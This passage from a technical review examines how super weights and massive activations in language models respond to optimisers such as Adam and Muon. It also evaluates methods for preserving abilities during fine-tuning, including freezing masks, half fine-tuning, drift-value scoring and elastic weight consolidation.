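| K-FAC | Uses the covariances of the layer's inputs and of its output gradients | M | 1/M |
| Shampoo | Uses roots of matrices built from past gradients | M | between 1 and √M |
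| Muon | Makes the singular values of the averaged gradient nearly equal | M | about 1 to 2 |

Only Sophia comes close to the theorem's rule for every kind of input. K-FAC approaches it when the channels are uncorrelated. Muon's upper figure of 2 applies only to down-projections shaped like OLMo-1B's, which has four times as many columns as rows. With that shape, full equalisation limits each column of the update to a length of 1, twice the root-mean-square length of 0.5.

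Muon is the most relevant of the four because developers have used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Qu and colleagues prove that, for one input, Muon converges to a solution proportional to x, the same solution that the smallest Newton step reaches. They also tested it on Llama2-7B, which Meta trained with Adam. Full fine-tuning on mathematics scored 57.4% with Muon and 61.7% with Adam. With LoRA, both optimizers scored about 59.6%.

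The researchers argue that a mismatch between the two optimizers explains the gap, since they found a similar problem in reverse when they used Adam to fine-tune a 561-million-weight model that they had trained with Muon. Larger changes under Muon to the weights with the largest inputs, including super weights, would explain the gap but not the reverse result. The researchers did not measure changes to individual weights.

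### How normalisation weakens the gradient

The single-layer argument treats δ(r) as a constant that cancels out. In a transformer, however, δ(r) depends on the massive activation itself, because later blocks normalise the hidden state before they use it. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square value, rms(x), and then multiplies each channel by a learned constant. With that constant left out, a gradient that passes back through RMSNorm is multiplied by

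(1/rms(x)) · (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and x̂ is x divided by its length. The first factor weakens the gradient in every channel. The second removes the part of the gradient that points along x, because making the whole vector longer does not change the normalised result. If one channel dominates x, that part is mostly the gradient in the dominating channel.

For a rough idea of the size, take a hidden state with 4,096 channels, in which one entry is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are 1. Its root-mean-square value is 15.66. The diagonal entry of the matrix is 0.0639 for an ordinary channel but only 0.00026 for the large one, a 245-fold difference. (If every entry were 1, both would be close to 1.)

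Normalisation nearly removes the dominating channel's direct gradient, but the channel still receives some gradient through the off-diagonal entries, because enlarging it shrinks all the others after normalisation. If the incoming gradients have equal sizes and random signs, the dominating channel's total gradient is about 1/16 the size of an ordinary channel's. If many of them point the same way, this reduction can disappear.

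A super weight writes into such a channel, so its row receives a weaker δ(r) at the tokens where the massive activation appears. The weakening is the same for every weight in the row and occurs only at those tokens. Suppose again that the input is 1,000 times the typical size at the first of 2,000 tokens, and that δ(r) is 245 times weaker there. The first token then contributes about 4 units to the super weight's gradient, against about 45 from the other tokens combined. The total is less than 1% larger than a neighbour's gradient.

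### Gradient paths around the normalisation

This damping is limited in pre-norm models, the usual modern design. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) points out that normalisation weakens only the gradient that passes through each block, while the skip connection carries the rest back unchanged.

Much of what the skip connection carries has already passed through a later normalisation while the massive activation was present. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or a few late blocks cancel the activation by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama2-7B, which has 64 blocks counting attention and MLP separately, the fourth block creates the massive activations and the sixty-second removes them. The cancelling block receives a normalised input, so its output should hardly respond to a small increase in the activation's size.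 If so, the increase would pass into the last layer, where no dominating channel remains to dampen its gradient.

The first token also receives a larger gradient than other tokens. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, explain that many later tokens attend to it, so their gradients flow back to it. They measured gradients at the normalised input of the attention blocks in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and in smaller models they trained themselves. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. In the previous example, a 100-fold increase at the first token would make the super weight's gradient about nine times that of its neighbours.

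The same measurements confirm that normalisation weakens the gradient most where activations are largest. The two effects roughly offset each other, since the size of the first token's gradient in the residual stream usually changed little across an attention block. These figures are for a token's gradient over all channels, so they do not show how much of it reaches the one channel that a super weight writes into.

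### What Adam does with a weak gradient

Scaling all of a weight's gradients up or down by the same factor makes little difference to Adam. If normalisation makes them 245 times smaller, both of Adam's running averages shrink accordingly, and the step stays almost the same.

The exception is a very small gradient, because Adam adds a constant, usually 0.00000001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A steady gradient of 0.0001 that shrinks 245-fold still produces 98% of a full step. A steady gradient of 0.000001 that shrinks by the same factor produces only 29%, because the constant is then larger than the gradient. Whether normalisation protects a super weight under Adam may therefore depend on the absolute size of its gradient.

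No one appears to have published the gradient at an individual super weight during fine-tuning. The closest measurements are in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* by McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), who studied pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-410m, a small open model. They took the rows of weights that write into each large channel and calculated how strongly the gradient pushed them to grow, relative to their size. The result was about 0.0001, far below the weight-decay coefficient of 0.01, which sets how strongly the optimizer shrinks weights towards zero. By that measure alone, the weights should have shrunk.

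After Adam's division, however, the push exceeded 0.01 for the largest channels as a group and stayed near zero for randomly chosen channels. The researchers conclude that Adam's scaling keeps the large channels from decaying. This is good evidence that a weak raw gradient can become a substantial update, but the measurements cover whole rows during the original training, not single weights during fine-tuning.

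Other research also suggests that Adam does not suppress updates where outliers occur. *S2D* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained with Adam developed far stronger outlier channels than models trained with plain gradient descent. Reducing how much the optimizer adapts each weight's step also reduced the outliers.

Large weights do not necessarily have large gradients either. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model and an image classifier and found that the largest gradients tended to fall on small weights, except in the final classification layer. A few super weights could still have large gradients without changing this overall pattern, but the finding makes it risky to assume that the thousands of largest weights all do.

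A large gradient does not identify an influential weight either. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, ranked weights by the product of each weight and its gradient, which estimates how much the loss responds to a given percentage change in that weight. When they zeroed about 1,500 weights chosen this way, Llama-3.2-3B gave almost no correct answers on most of their tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by value alone did much less damage.

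### Measured curvature and sensitivity

Subramanian and colleagues tested the predicted curvature directly in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They moved a weight up and down by a small amount ε, recorded the loss L each time, and estimated the curvature as

(L(w + ε) − 2L(w) + L(w − ε)) / ε²

They did this for three candidate super weights per layer and compared each with a random weight in the same matrix, giving 240 pairs. A second test used five candidates per layer. They changed each weight by 0.0001 and compared the resulting changes in loss. Both tests used 50 inputs.

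| Candidate relative to a random weight | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 2.48 | 0.86 | 74.5 |
| Change in loss | 3.39 | 1.09 | 72.0 |

If M is between 5 and 10, as in most layers of this model, the curvature ratio should be between 25 and 100. In the layers where M is about 50, it should be about 2,500. The median ratio was 0.86, so in at least half of the pairs the candidate had lower curvature than the random weight. The researchers attribute the shortfall partly to noise and take the mean and the long tail as support for the direction of the effect.

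A mean ratio above 1 is weak evidence that the candidates are more sensitive than their partners, because ratios can rise far above 1 but can't fall below 0. If a candidate is four times as sensitive as its partner in half the pairs and a quarter as sensitive in the other half, the mean ratio is 2.1, even though neither group is more sensitive overall. Two equally sensitive groups could easily produce a median ratio near 1 and a few very large values. The researchers describe their candidates as 3 to 72 times more sensitive, but 3 is the mean and 72 is the maximum, so the range leaves out the typical case.

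Rounding may have added to the noise. A loss of about 3, stored as a 32-bit number, can be wrong by about 0.00000012. If ε was 0.0001, as in the second test, errors of that size could shift the estimated curvature by up to 48, whatever its true value.

These tests are also a poor check on the theory because of how the weights were chosen. The researchers selected candidates in every layer, although known super weights occur in only a few. They did not zero the candidates to check whether the model depends on them. They also compared each candidate with a weight from anywhere in the matrix, but the M² ratio applies only to weights in the same row, which share h(r). A low ratio could therefore mean that the theory is wrong, that the candidates are not super weights, or that the rows differ. The data do not show the M²-fold curvature that the claim of automatic protection depends on.

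### Training the highest-ranked weights alone

If the optimizer suppressed updates at important weights, training only those weights should barely move them. We can check this against runs in which Subramanian and colleagues trained only the highest-ranked weights, using AdamW and a learning rate of 0.0001. In some runs they also trained the eight weights surrounding each selected one in the matrix, in case the selected weights needed their neighbours to change too. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, where guessing scores about 25%.

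| Weights trained | Number | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Highest-ranked | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| | 1,000 | about 25% | 26.1% |
| | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Highest-ranked and their neighbours | about 900 | 24.96% | 26.3% |
| | about 9,000 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| | about 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random, in down-projections (one seed) | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |

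Nearly all of the highest-ranked weights are large weights, not known super weights, and they changed substantially. Three passes over the 2,251 training questions in batches of 16 take about 422 steps. At 0.0001 per step, a weight can move by about 0.042, which is 20% of the average magnitude of 0.206. The measured changes averaged 8.19%, or about 40% of that limit. If the optimizer had made the steps 50 times smaller, the limit would have been 0.4%. The largest recorded change, 30.89%, also fits ordinary Adam steps, because a weight of 0.137 could change by that much in 422 steps.

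Subramanian and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to training the weights directly, which they say imposes large changes from outside that override the natural protection. But these steps came from the same optimizer and learning rate as in their LoRA runs. The only difference is that the other weights could not change. If curvature restrained a super weight's steps, it should have done so here too.

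Another appendix attributes the collapse to the opposite mechanism, a feedback loop in which large weights produce large activations, then large gradients, then large updates. Adam does not turn a large gradient into a large update, so this explanation has the same weakness as the suppression argument. Updates of ordinary size are enough to explain a collapse if some of the trained weights have very large inputs, because each update then changes the output a lot.

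They also offer a geometric argument for why training so few weights works poorly. If the useful directions for fine-tuning lie at random among all 1.28 billion weights of OLMo-1B, 8,192 chosen weights capture about 0.0006% of them on average. The researchers acknowledge that this can explain a modest disadvantage but not a collapse, because it applies equally to the randomly chosen weights, and training those improved the model. The assumption that these directions are random is also doubtful, because gradients depend on the structure of the model and its inputs.

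The random-mask control shows that training so few weights didn't cause the failure, but it doesn't show which property of the highest-ranked weights did. These weights have large values and also cluster in certain rows. In OLMo-7B, the 10,000 largest occupy only 573 row numbers, so many of them write into the same channels and their changes can add up. A control that matched the rows or the inputs would distinguish between these possible causes.

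The learning rate may be a simpler cause. All the runs used 0.0001, and in one OLMo-1B run with neighbours the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, a common sign that steps are too large. In other runs the training loss fell while perplexity on held-out text rose sharply, which looks more like severe overfitting. OLMo-1B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-choice test, also fell from 61.6% before training to 53.2% after training the top 100 weights and 50.7%, about chance, after training the top 1,000. A rank-1 LoRA with 4,096 trainable parameters still scored 59.6%.

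Other methods train selected important weights successfully, so the collapse is not inevitable. Under Adam, a weight whose input is 50 times the typical size needs a learning rate about 50 times lower for its updates to have an ordinary effect on the output. Subramanian and colleagues did not try lower rates, so we can't tell from their runs whether these weights are unsuitable for training or need much smaller steps.

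## Freezing selected weights to preserve general capabilities

A freezing mask is a list of weights that must keep their original values during fine-tuning. Models trained with one often retain more of their earlier abilities than fully fine-tuned models. But freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights often helps too, so an advantage over full fine-tuning doesn't show that the mask protected the right weights. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) measured both effects in language models and could not distinguish a mask of the largest weights from random masks of the same size.

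### How to run a fair test

A fair test compares full fine-tuning, fine-tuning with the chosen mask, and fine-tuning with a random mask.

1. Choose the mask and count the frozen weights in each matrix.
2. Draw a random mask that freezes the same number of weights in each matrix.
3. Train every version on the same data and in the same number format. After each optimizer step, copy the original values back into the frozen positions.
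4. Confirm that the frozen weights still match the originals bit for bit.
5. Compare retention between runs that do equally well on the new task, and repeat with several seeds.

For the super weight of Llama2-7B, the training loop in PyTorch could look like this:

```python
W = model.model.layers[1].mlp.down_proj.weight
mask = torch.zeros_like(W, dtype=torch.bool)
mask[2533, 7890] = True
saved = W.detach()[mask].clone()

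for batch in loader:
    model(**batch).loss.backward()
    W.grad[mask] = 0              # no gradient step
    optimizer.step()
    with torch.no_grad():
        W[mask] = saved           # undoes weight decay
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

AdamW can change a weight even when its gradient is set to zero, because it also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a weight with no gradient loses about 0.04% of its value over 422 steps and 0.3% over 3,000. If the mask is switched on partway through training, Adam's running average of earlier gradients will keep moving the weight for a while. Copying the original value back undoes both changes. If the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy, the value has to be restored there too, or a checkpoint saved from that copy will contain the altered weight.

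A mask can also appear to protect a model when it only slows training. In Aguilar's main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned 150 invented facts over 40 passes through the data. A fact counted as learned if the model ranked the right answer above nine wrong ones. Retention was the model's accuracy on the worst of three multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 25%. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 cut retention from 57.7% to 26.3%. At half that rate, retention fell only to 40.5%, and the model still learned 99% of the facts. Any mask should therefore have to beat ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

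Matching runs by their score on the new task is harder when they all score about 99%, because one run may have reached that level early and then kept changing the model, while another reached it only at the end.

The number format also affects how much capability a model keeps. With one of Aguilar's masks, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept an accuracy of 62.5% in ordinary bf16 but only 52.4% with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random to preserve small updates on average. The model learned about 99% of the facts in both cases. Comparing a masked run in ordinary bf16 with an unmasked run in 32-bit would therefore mistake the effect of rounding for an effect of the mask.

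### Freezing a random half of the model

Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HFT*, tested a mask that ignores the importance of weights. Their method, half fine-tuning, randomly chooses two of the four attention matrices in each layer to train. The MLP block has three matrices, so the method trains two of them in half of the layers and one in the other half. It always trains the word embeddings and the output layer.

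Two Llama 2 models were trained on instructions and example answers. The table gives their average scores on six tests of the general abilities that this training should improve, and on three tests of factual knowledge from the original training.

| Model | Version | General abilities | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Before fine-tuning | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 41.0 | 14.7 |
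| | Half fine-tuning | 42.9 | 18.1 |
| Llama2-13B | Before fine-tuning | 45.0 | 15.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 4.9 |
| | Half fine-tuning | 50.1 | 7.8 |

Half fine-tuning did better on both measures, so its higher retention did not come simply from learning less. It also took about 30% less training time. Some of the knowledge loss may be superficial, because these tests count only exact matches and an instruction-tuned model may phrase a correct answer differently. LoRA kept more knowledge in the 7B model, averaging 22.2, but reached only 38.0 on general abilities.

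Restoring weights after training had a similar effect on knowledge. When Hui and colleagues reset half of the fully fine-tuned 7B model's matrices to their original values, its knowledge score rose from 14.7 to 16.0, although its general score fell slightly. They found the same pattern in Meta's chat version of the model. Much of the original behaviour therefore seems recoverable without identifying particular weights.

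Results on a sequence of eight tasks suggest that it matters which half is chosen, although the researchers call their method insensitive to this choice. Full fine-tuning ended with an average score of 45.7. Choosing matrices at random from the whole model raised the score to 46.9, training every other layer to 47.9, and balancing the choice by matrix type to 51.3. Performance on earlier tasks also fell least with the balanced choice, by 5.6% compared with 10.2% for full fine-tuning. None of these strategies ranks weights by importance, so the difference must come from how the frozen weights are distributed.

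### Freezing the largest weights

NanoAdam, the optimizer that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains only small weights, on the theory that large ones hold the most useful features from the original training. At regular intervals it selects the weights with the smallest absolute values, and it applies Adam only to those. In the language experiments, the selected share started at 10% and fell to 4%. Small weights tend to stay small, so the selection changes slowly, and in one run more than 80% of the weights never changed. A super weight is very unlikely to be among the smallest 10%, so NanoAdam would normally freeze it along with most of the model.

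The researchers compared three rules for choosing which 1% of weights to train in BERT-base, a small language model, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Training the smallest weights gave the best accuracy, followed by random weights and then the largest. They used one seed and the same learning rate for all three rules, and measured only how well the model learned the new task.

They tested forgetting only in image classifiers, which learned CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects, and then Flowers102, a set of flower species.

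| Model | Optimizer | CIFAR-10 before flowers | Flowers102 | CIFAR-10 after flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | AdamW | 99.3% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| | NanoAdam | 99.4% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| ResNet101 | AdamW | 97.7% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| | NanoAdam | 96.3% | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| ResNet18 | AdamW | 95.6% | 56.6% | 27.6% |
| | NanoAdam | 92.5% | 70.7% | 64.2% |

The gains in the two ResNets are large, but the two optimizers differed in several ways. NanoAdam trained at most 1% of the weights at a time, and its learning rates were seven to ten times those of AdamW. AdamW's poor results on flowers suggest that its settings did not suit the task. The forgetting test also didn't include a random mask, so the benefit could come from training few weights rather than from training small ones.

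Aguilar ran the missing control in a language model. The idea for the mask came from how bf16 training without a master copy loses small updates. At a learning rate of 0.0001, ordinary rounding rounds away typical updates to weights with magnitudes above about 0.031, which make up 35.2% of the MLP weights in Qwen3-1.7B. Aguilar used stochastic rounding to prevent this accidental freezing, then froze the large weights deliberately.

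| Comparison | Difference in retention, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large-weight mask against full fine-tuning | +4.3 ± 1.1 |
| Large-weight mask against random mask | +0.9 ± 1.8 |
| The same, with attention also frozen | −1.7 ± 1.4 |

The ± figures are standard errors. Freezing the large weights clearly helped, but judging by the middle row, freezing random weights would have recovered about 3.4 of the 4.3 points. That row is too imprecise to rule out a real advantage from freezing large weights, since the range within two standard errors is −2.7 to +4.5. Full fine-tuning may also have left the model too close to chance for differences between masks to show.

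The last row is more informative because its range, from −4.5 to +1.1, leaves little room for an advantage. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to whether freezing it will help. These results do not show that all choices of weights are equally good, since a different way of choosing them beat random selection by 7.6 points in a similar set-up.

### Choosing weights by the damage an update would do

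The selection rule that did beat random masks ignores the size of the weight. In a layer that computes y = Wx, changing the weight in row i and column j by δ changes output i by δ · x(j), whatever the weight's current value. Aguilar assumes that training changes all weights by similar amounts and with unrelated signs, which is a reasonable approximation for Adam. The expected squared disturbance from each weight is then proportional to

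drift-value(i, j) = r(i)² · average of x(j)²

where r(i)² estimates how strongly output i affects the rest of the MLP block. Computing the score takes one pass over some text, with no gradients. In the down-projection, r(i) is the same for every row, so all the weights in a column get the same score. A large input therefore marks a whole column for freezing, including weights close to zero.

Aguilar froze all the attention matrices in Qwen3-1.7B and 35.2% of each MLP matrix, using different methods to choose which MLP weights to freeze. In the table, RIA combines a weight's size with the size of its input, as Wanda does, but compares the weight with others in its row and column. SSU (source-shielded updates) freezes whole columns, and Fisher scores weights by their squared gradients. The results are averages over nine seeds.

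| Frozen weights | Retention | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | 26.3% | 98.8% |
| Attention only | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Attention and random MLP weights | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| Attention and highest RIA scores | 42.9% | 99.0% |
| Attention and highest Wanda scores | 45.8% | 98.7% |
| Attention and SSU columns | 48.7% | 98.8% |
| Attention and highest drift-values | 50.2% | 99.0% |
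| Attention and highest Fisher scores | 51.1% | 98.9% |

The original model scored 57.7%. Of the 23.9 points that the drift-value mask recovered, 9.3 came from freezing attention, 7.0 from freezing MLP weights at random and 7.6 from choosing those weights by drift-value instead. The choice of weights therefore accounts for only about a third of the recovery in this experiment. The last three masks are too close to rank, because Aguilar treats a difference as established only if it exceeds both 3.1 points and twice its standard error.

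A weight's importance for pruning is a poor guide to whether to freeze it, which is why Wanda did worse than drift-value. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input. This suits pruning, where removing a large weight does more damage because the weight changes by its full value. An Adam step changes large and small weights by about the same amount, so the effects of those changes differ mainly because of the inputs. In a closely related comparison, scoring weights by input size alone gave a retention of 49.2%, against 50.0% for the full drift-value.

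The best mask also doesn't seem to depend on where the model stores particular facts. Replacing the sample text with random tokens gave 50.3%, and computing the scores from 64 times as much text hardly changed the result. These findings fit a simpler explanation, that the mask protects weights whose inputs are large across many texts.

The highest-ranked weights provide only part of the benefit. In one control, Aguilar froze the top 5% by drift-value, roughly 50 million weights, and chose the rest of the mask at random. Retention was 3.2 points lower than with the full ranking, so the top 5% appears to provide a little over half of the advantage over a random mask.

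Freezing MLP weights chosen by drift-value preserved 2.9 to 15.2 points more accuracy than freezing randomly chosen ones, across six models from three families. This advantage was usually about a third of the accuracy that the model still lost with attention frozen. Choosing by drift-value should therefore preserve about ten extra points when accuracy drops by 30 with attention frozen, but only about three when it drops by less than ten. In Qwen3-1.7B, halving the learning rate reduced the drop to 8.8 points and the advantage to 2.8.

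*LoKI*, by Wang, Ping and colleagues, defines importance differently, scoring each row of every down-projection by how much the row's output contributes to the model's answers on MMLU. To measure this contribution, the method scales the output from zero to its actual value in seven steps and averages the gradient of the answer's score over those steps. For each question, it lists the lowest-scoring rows in each layer. It then trains the rows listed most often, with the same number in every layer, and freezes everything else.

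Wang and colleagues report significantly better retention than other methods that train few parameters, and similar or better results on the new tasks. Forgetting increased when they ignored the limit per layer and trained the rows with the lowest scores overall. As with half fine-tuning, how the trainable weights are spread through the model seems to matter. A test of this method should measure retention on something other than MMLU, since the scores used to choose the mask come from MMLU questions.

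The method may not protect a super weight. As printed, the formula averages gradients without multiplying them by the size of the output, and normalisation can make the gradient very small in a channel that holds a massive activation. The super weight's row could therefore score low and become trainable. Checking whether row 2533 of layer 1 is among the trainable rows would settle this for Llama2-7B.

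### When the inputs to frozen weights change

A weight is multiplied by its input, and training other weights can change that input even when the weight itself is frozen. Aguilar tested how much this matters in VGG-8, a small image classifier without a residual stream. Aguilar froze 40% or 70% of the units (hidden-layer channels) in a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of objects, and then trained the model to recognise digits. In half of the runs, Aguilar also cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones, so that training could not change the frozen units' inputs.

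One selection rule, removal-value, starts from a unit's capacity, c, which is its typical activation multiplied by the length of its vector of outgoing weights. In a layer with N units and a total capacity of E, the score is

removal-value = N · c / (E − c)

The other rule is DEFT, which Mobahi and Bartlett introduced in 2026 together with the idea of cutting the connections. DEFT also compares a unit's capacity with that of the remaining units, but recalculates the comparison as it removes units one by one.

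| Units frozen | How chosen | Old-task accuracy, connections kept | Old-task accuracy, connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Random | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| | DEFT | 6.2% | 13.9% |
| | Removal-value | 6.7% | 18.5% |
| 70% | Random | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| | DEFT | 5.1% | 52.1% |
| | Removal-value | 5.6% | 57.3% |

All versions reached 80 to 82% on the digits. With the connections in place, choosing important units was no better than choosing random ones, and most of the old ability disappeared even with 70% of the units frozen. Cutting the connections made the choice of units matter a great deal. But full fine-tuning without a mask, at a learning rate twenty times lower, kept 32.6%, more than any version with 40% of the units frozen.

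In a transformer, a frozen MLP unit takes its input from the residual stream, so cutting connections between MLP units leaves most paths into it open. Aguilar tested such cuts in DINOv3, an image transformer, while it was being trained to recognise three-dimensional shapes. Retention was 4.4% with the cuts and 3.0% without them; the original model scored 72.8%.

Measurements in Qwen3-1.7B explain why Aguilar freezes attention first. When some of the MLP units were frozen, training still changed their inputs. Attention accounted for about 49% of that change and trainable MLP units for 27%. The other 24% came from earlier frozen units, whose outputs had changed because their own inputs had. Freezing attention as well reduced the loss of retention by 57%.

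Freezing the embeddings and the first few layers also fixes the inputs to those layers, because nothing trainable comes before them. They therefore compute exactly what they did before fine-tuning. In Llama2-7B, freezing the embeddings and layers 0 and 1 would preserve the super weight, its input and its immediate output for any given text, but later layers could still process that output differently.

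In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that freezing the bottom layers can help considerably, but for a different reason. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

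The model still had most of the knowledge. The researchers briefly retrained it on questions about half of the first group, then tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of the test questions correctly when they retrained it within the first 150 steps of the new task, and 96% when they retrained it at the end. They call this spurious forgetting, because the model keeps the knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task. They trace much of the damage to the embeddings and lower layers.

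Freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods tested that store no old training data reached at most 22%. Mixing some of the old data into the new training also restored performance, but freezing doesn't require that data. Still, 44% is far below the 96% that retraining could recover. The experiment supports protecting the bottom layers, but it doesn't show that protecting super weights caused the improvement, since each frozen layer contains many other weights.

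In Aguilar's image experiment, freezing the whole original model and adding new units preserved the old ability best. This kept 72.5% accuracy on the old images and reached 86.8% on the new shapes. The drift-value mask kept 44.0% on the old images and reached 88.2% on the new shapes, without enlarging the model.

### Training the important weights instead

Some methods do the opposite and train the weights they rank as most important. LIFT, published in 2025, trains the top 5% of positions in each matrix, selecting the principal weights that Zhu and colleagues later used in their study of reinforcement learning. The LIFT paper reports better retention than with full fine-tuning. Aguilar notes that Super-Tuning, which Ilin and others published in July 2026, uses the Wanda score to choose which weights to train.

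LIFT and NanoAdam both freeze at least 90% of the weights they select from at any one time. For that reason alone, each could retain more general capability than full fine-tuning, even though their approaches seem to be opposites. The pattern is similar for methods that freeze entire blocks. AWARe, a 2026 method by Liao and others, trains attention and freezes the MLP blocks, while Aguilar freezes attention and trains most of the MLP weights. Both groups report benefits for retention, though in different set-ups.

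The methods also measure importance differently. A principal weight is large in the dominant pattern of its matrix. A weight with a high Wanda score contributes a lot to the current output, while changing a weight with a high drift-value would disturb the output. A nearly zero weight in a super weight's column can have one of the highest drift-values in the matrix but a Wanda score near zero. So training the weights with high Wanda scores and freezing those with high drift-values may conflict for only some weights.

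The policies conflict only if the same group of weights is better both to train and to freeze. A direct test would rank the weights once, then separately train the top 5%, the bottom 5% and a random 5%, each at its best learning rate, and compare how well each model retains its general capabilities at equal performance on the new task. Subramanian and colleagues' models collapsed when only their largest weights were trained, but this doesn't refute LIFT, which ranks the weights differently.

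MacDrop, an older method that Oh and colleagues introduced in 2024, temporarily sets some of the massive weights to zero at random during training, often at first and then less and less. It is designed for LoRA and similar methods, which already keep the original weights fixed, and it aims to make the adapter depend less on the massive weights. Oh and colleagues report that it generally improves performance on new tasks. This result is compatible with the idea that permanently changing the massive weights would be harmful, but it is not a test of whether freezing them preserves earlier abilities.

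### Freezing only the super weights

None of these experiments froze only a model's super weights and measured retention. The masks in Aguilar's language experiments cover at least a fifth of the MLP weights, and half fine-tuning freezes half of the model. Aguilar's scores also exclude the first four tokens of each sample text, where massive activations usually appear. The scores may therefore miss the large inputs that make a super weight influential.

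Half fine-tuning offers an easy first check of whether freezing a super weight improves retention. Its random selection freezes the down-projection that contains Llama2-7B's super weight in about half of all runs. With enough runs using different seeds, researchers could compare retention when this matrix is frozen and when it is trained. A difference would not prove that the super weight was responsible, because the matrix contains about 45 million weights, but finding no difference would make a large effect unlikely.

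A direct test in Llama2-7B could freeze only the super weight in one set of runs and, in another, the weight's whole column and the two rows that compute its input, a total of 12,288 weights. The second set needs a control that freezes the same number of randomly chosen weights. Freezing one random weight is almost the same as full fine-tuning, so a better control for the first set would be to freeze another large weight in the same row.

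Testing the effect of freezing a single weight may take many runs. With nine seeds, Aguilar did not count differences under 3.1 percentage points as established, even for masks that froze hundreds of millions of weights. Freezing one weight could have a real but smaller effect that might be undetectable with nine seeds.

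## Penalising weight changes, and limiting changes in output

A penalty on weight changes protects weights less strictly than a freezing mask. Every weight can still move, but moving it adds a penalty to the training loss, and this penalty grows faster for weights that seem more important. Kirkpatrick and others introduced the best-known penalty of this kind, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. Other methods instead limit how far the model's outputs move from those of the original model. The two approaches are related because EWC's penalty estimates the change in output, though for some kinds of training that estimate is hundreds of times too low.

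### How elastic weight consolidation works

EWC trains the model to minimise

new-task loss + (λ/2) · Σ F(i) · (θ(i) − θ*(i))², summed over all weights i

where θ(i) is the current value of a weight, θ*(i) is its original value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F(i) is the weight's diagonal Fisher information, which is the average of its squared gradients. To estimate it, a user runs the original model on text that represents the abilities to keep, computes the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the weight, squares it and averages the results. A high F(i) means that a small change to the weight strongly affects the model's predictions.

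Suppose a model has two weights, with F(1) = 9 and F(2) = 1, and that the new task requires only that their changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, add up to 1. The new-task loss is ½(1 − Δ₁ − Δ₂)², and the harm to earlier abilities is ½(9Δ₁² + Δ₂²).

| Penalty | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Share of the new task learned | Harm to earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.25 |
| Same for both weights | 0.46 | 0.46 | 92% | 1.05 |
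| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 92% | 0.38 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 53% | 0.12 |

EWC moves the second weight nine times as far as the first. The uniform penalty allows the same amount of learning but does almost three times as much harm, so most of the benefit here comes from the Fisher weighting rather than from keeping changes small in general. A higher λ reduces the harm further, but the model then learns only about half of the new task.

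*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the formula comes from Bayesian statistics. EWC uses what the old data imply about the weights as the starting belief for the new task, and approximates that belief with a bell curve centred on the old weights. This gives a penalty of ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ lists the changes in all the weights. For a model with a billion weights, the full matrix F would have a billion billion entries, so EWC usually keeps only the diagonal and ignores interactions between weights.

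The same expression estimates how much the model's output changes. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) · log(p(token) / q(token)), summed over all possible next tokens

where p holds the original model's probabilities and q the fine-tuned model's. It is zero only if the two models agree completely. For small weight changes, the average KL divergence over a text is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, if F comes from the same text.

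### What the penalty leaves out

The right λ depends on the scale of F, so a value that works in one set-up doesn't show what will work in another. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 for its EWC baseline. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which estimates F from 100 batches of text and does not normalise it, tests values from 1,000 to 40,000.

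EWC also has no effect on the first training step, because the slope of its penalty, λF(i)(θ(i) − θ*(i)), is zero while a weight still has its original value. With Adam, a super weight would still take a full-sized first step, and the penalty could only pull it back afterwards.

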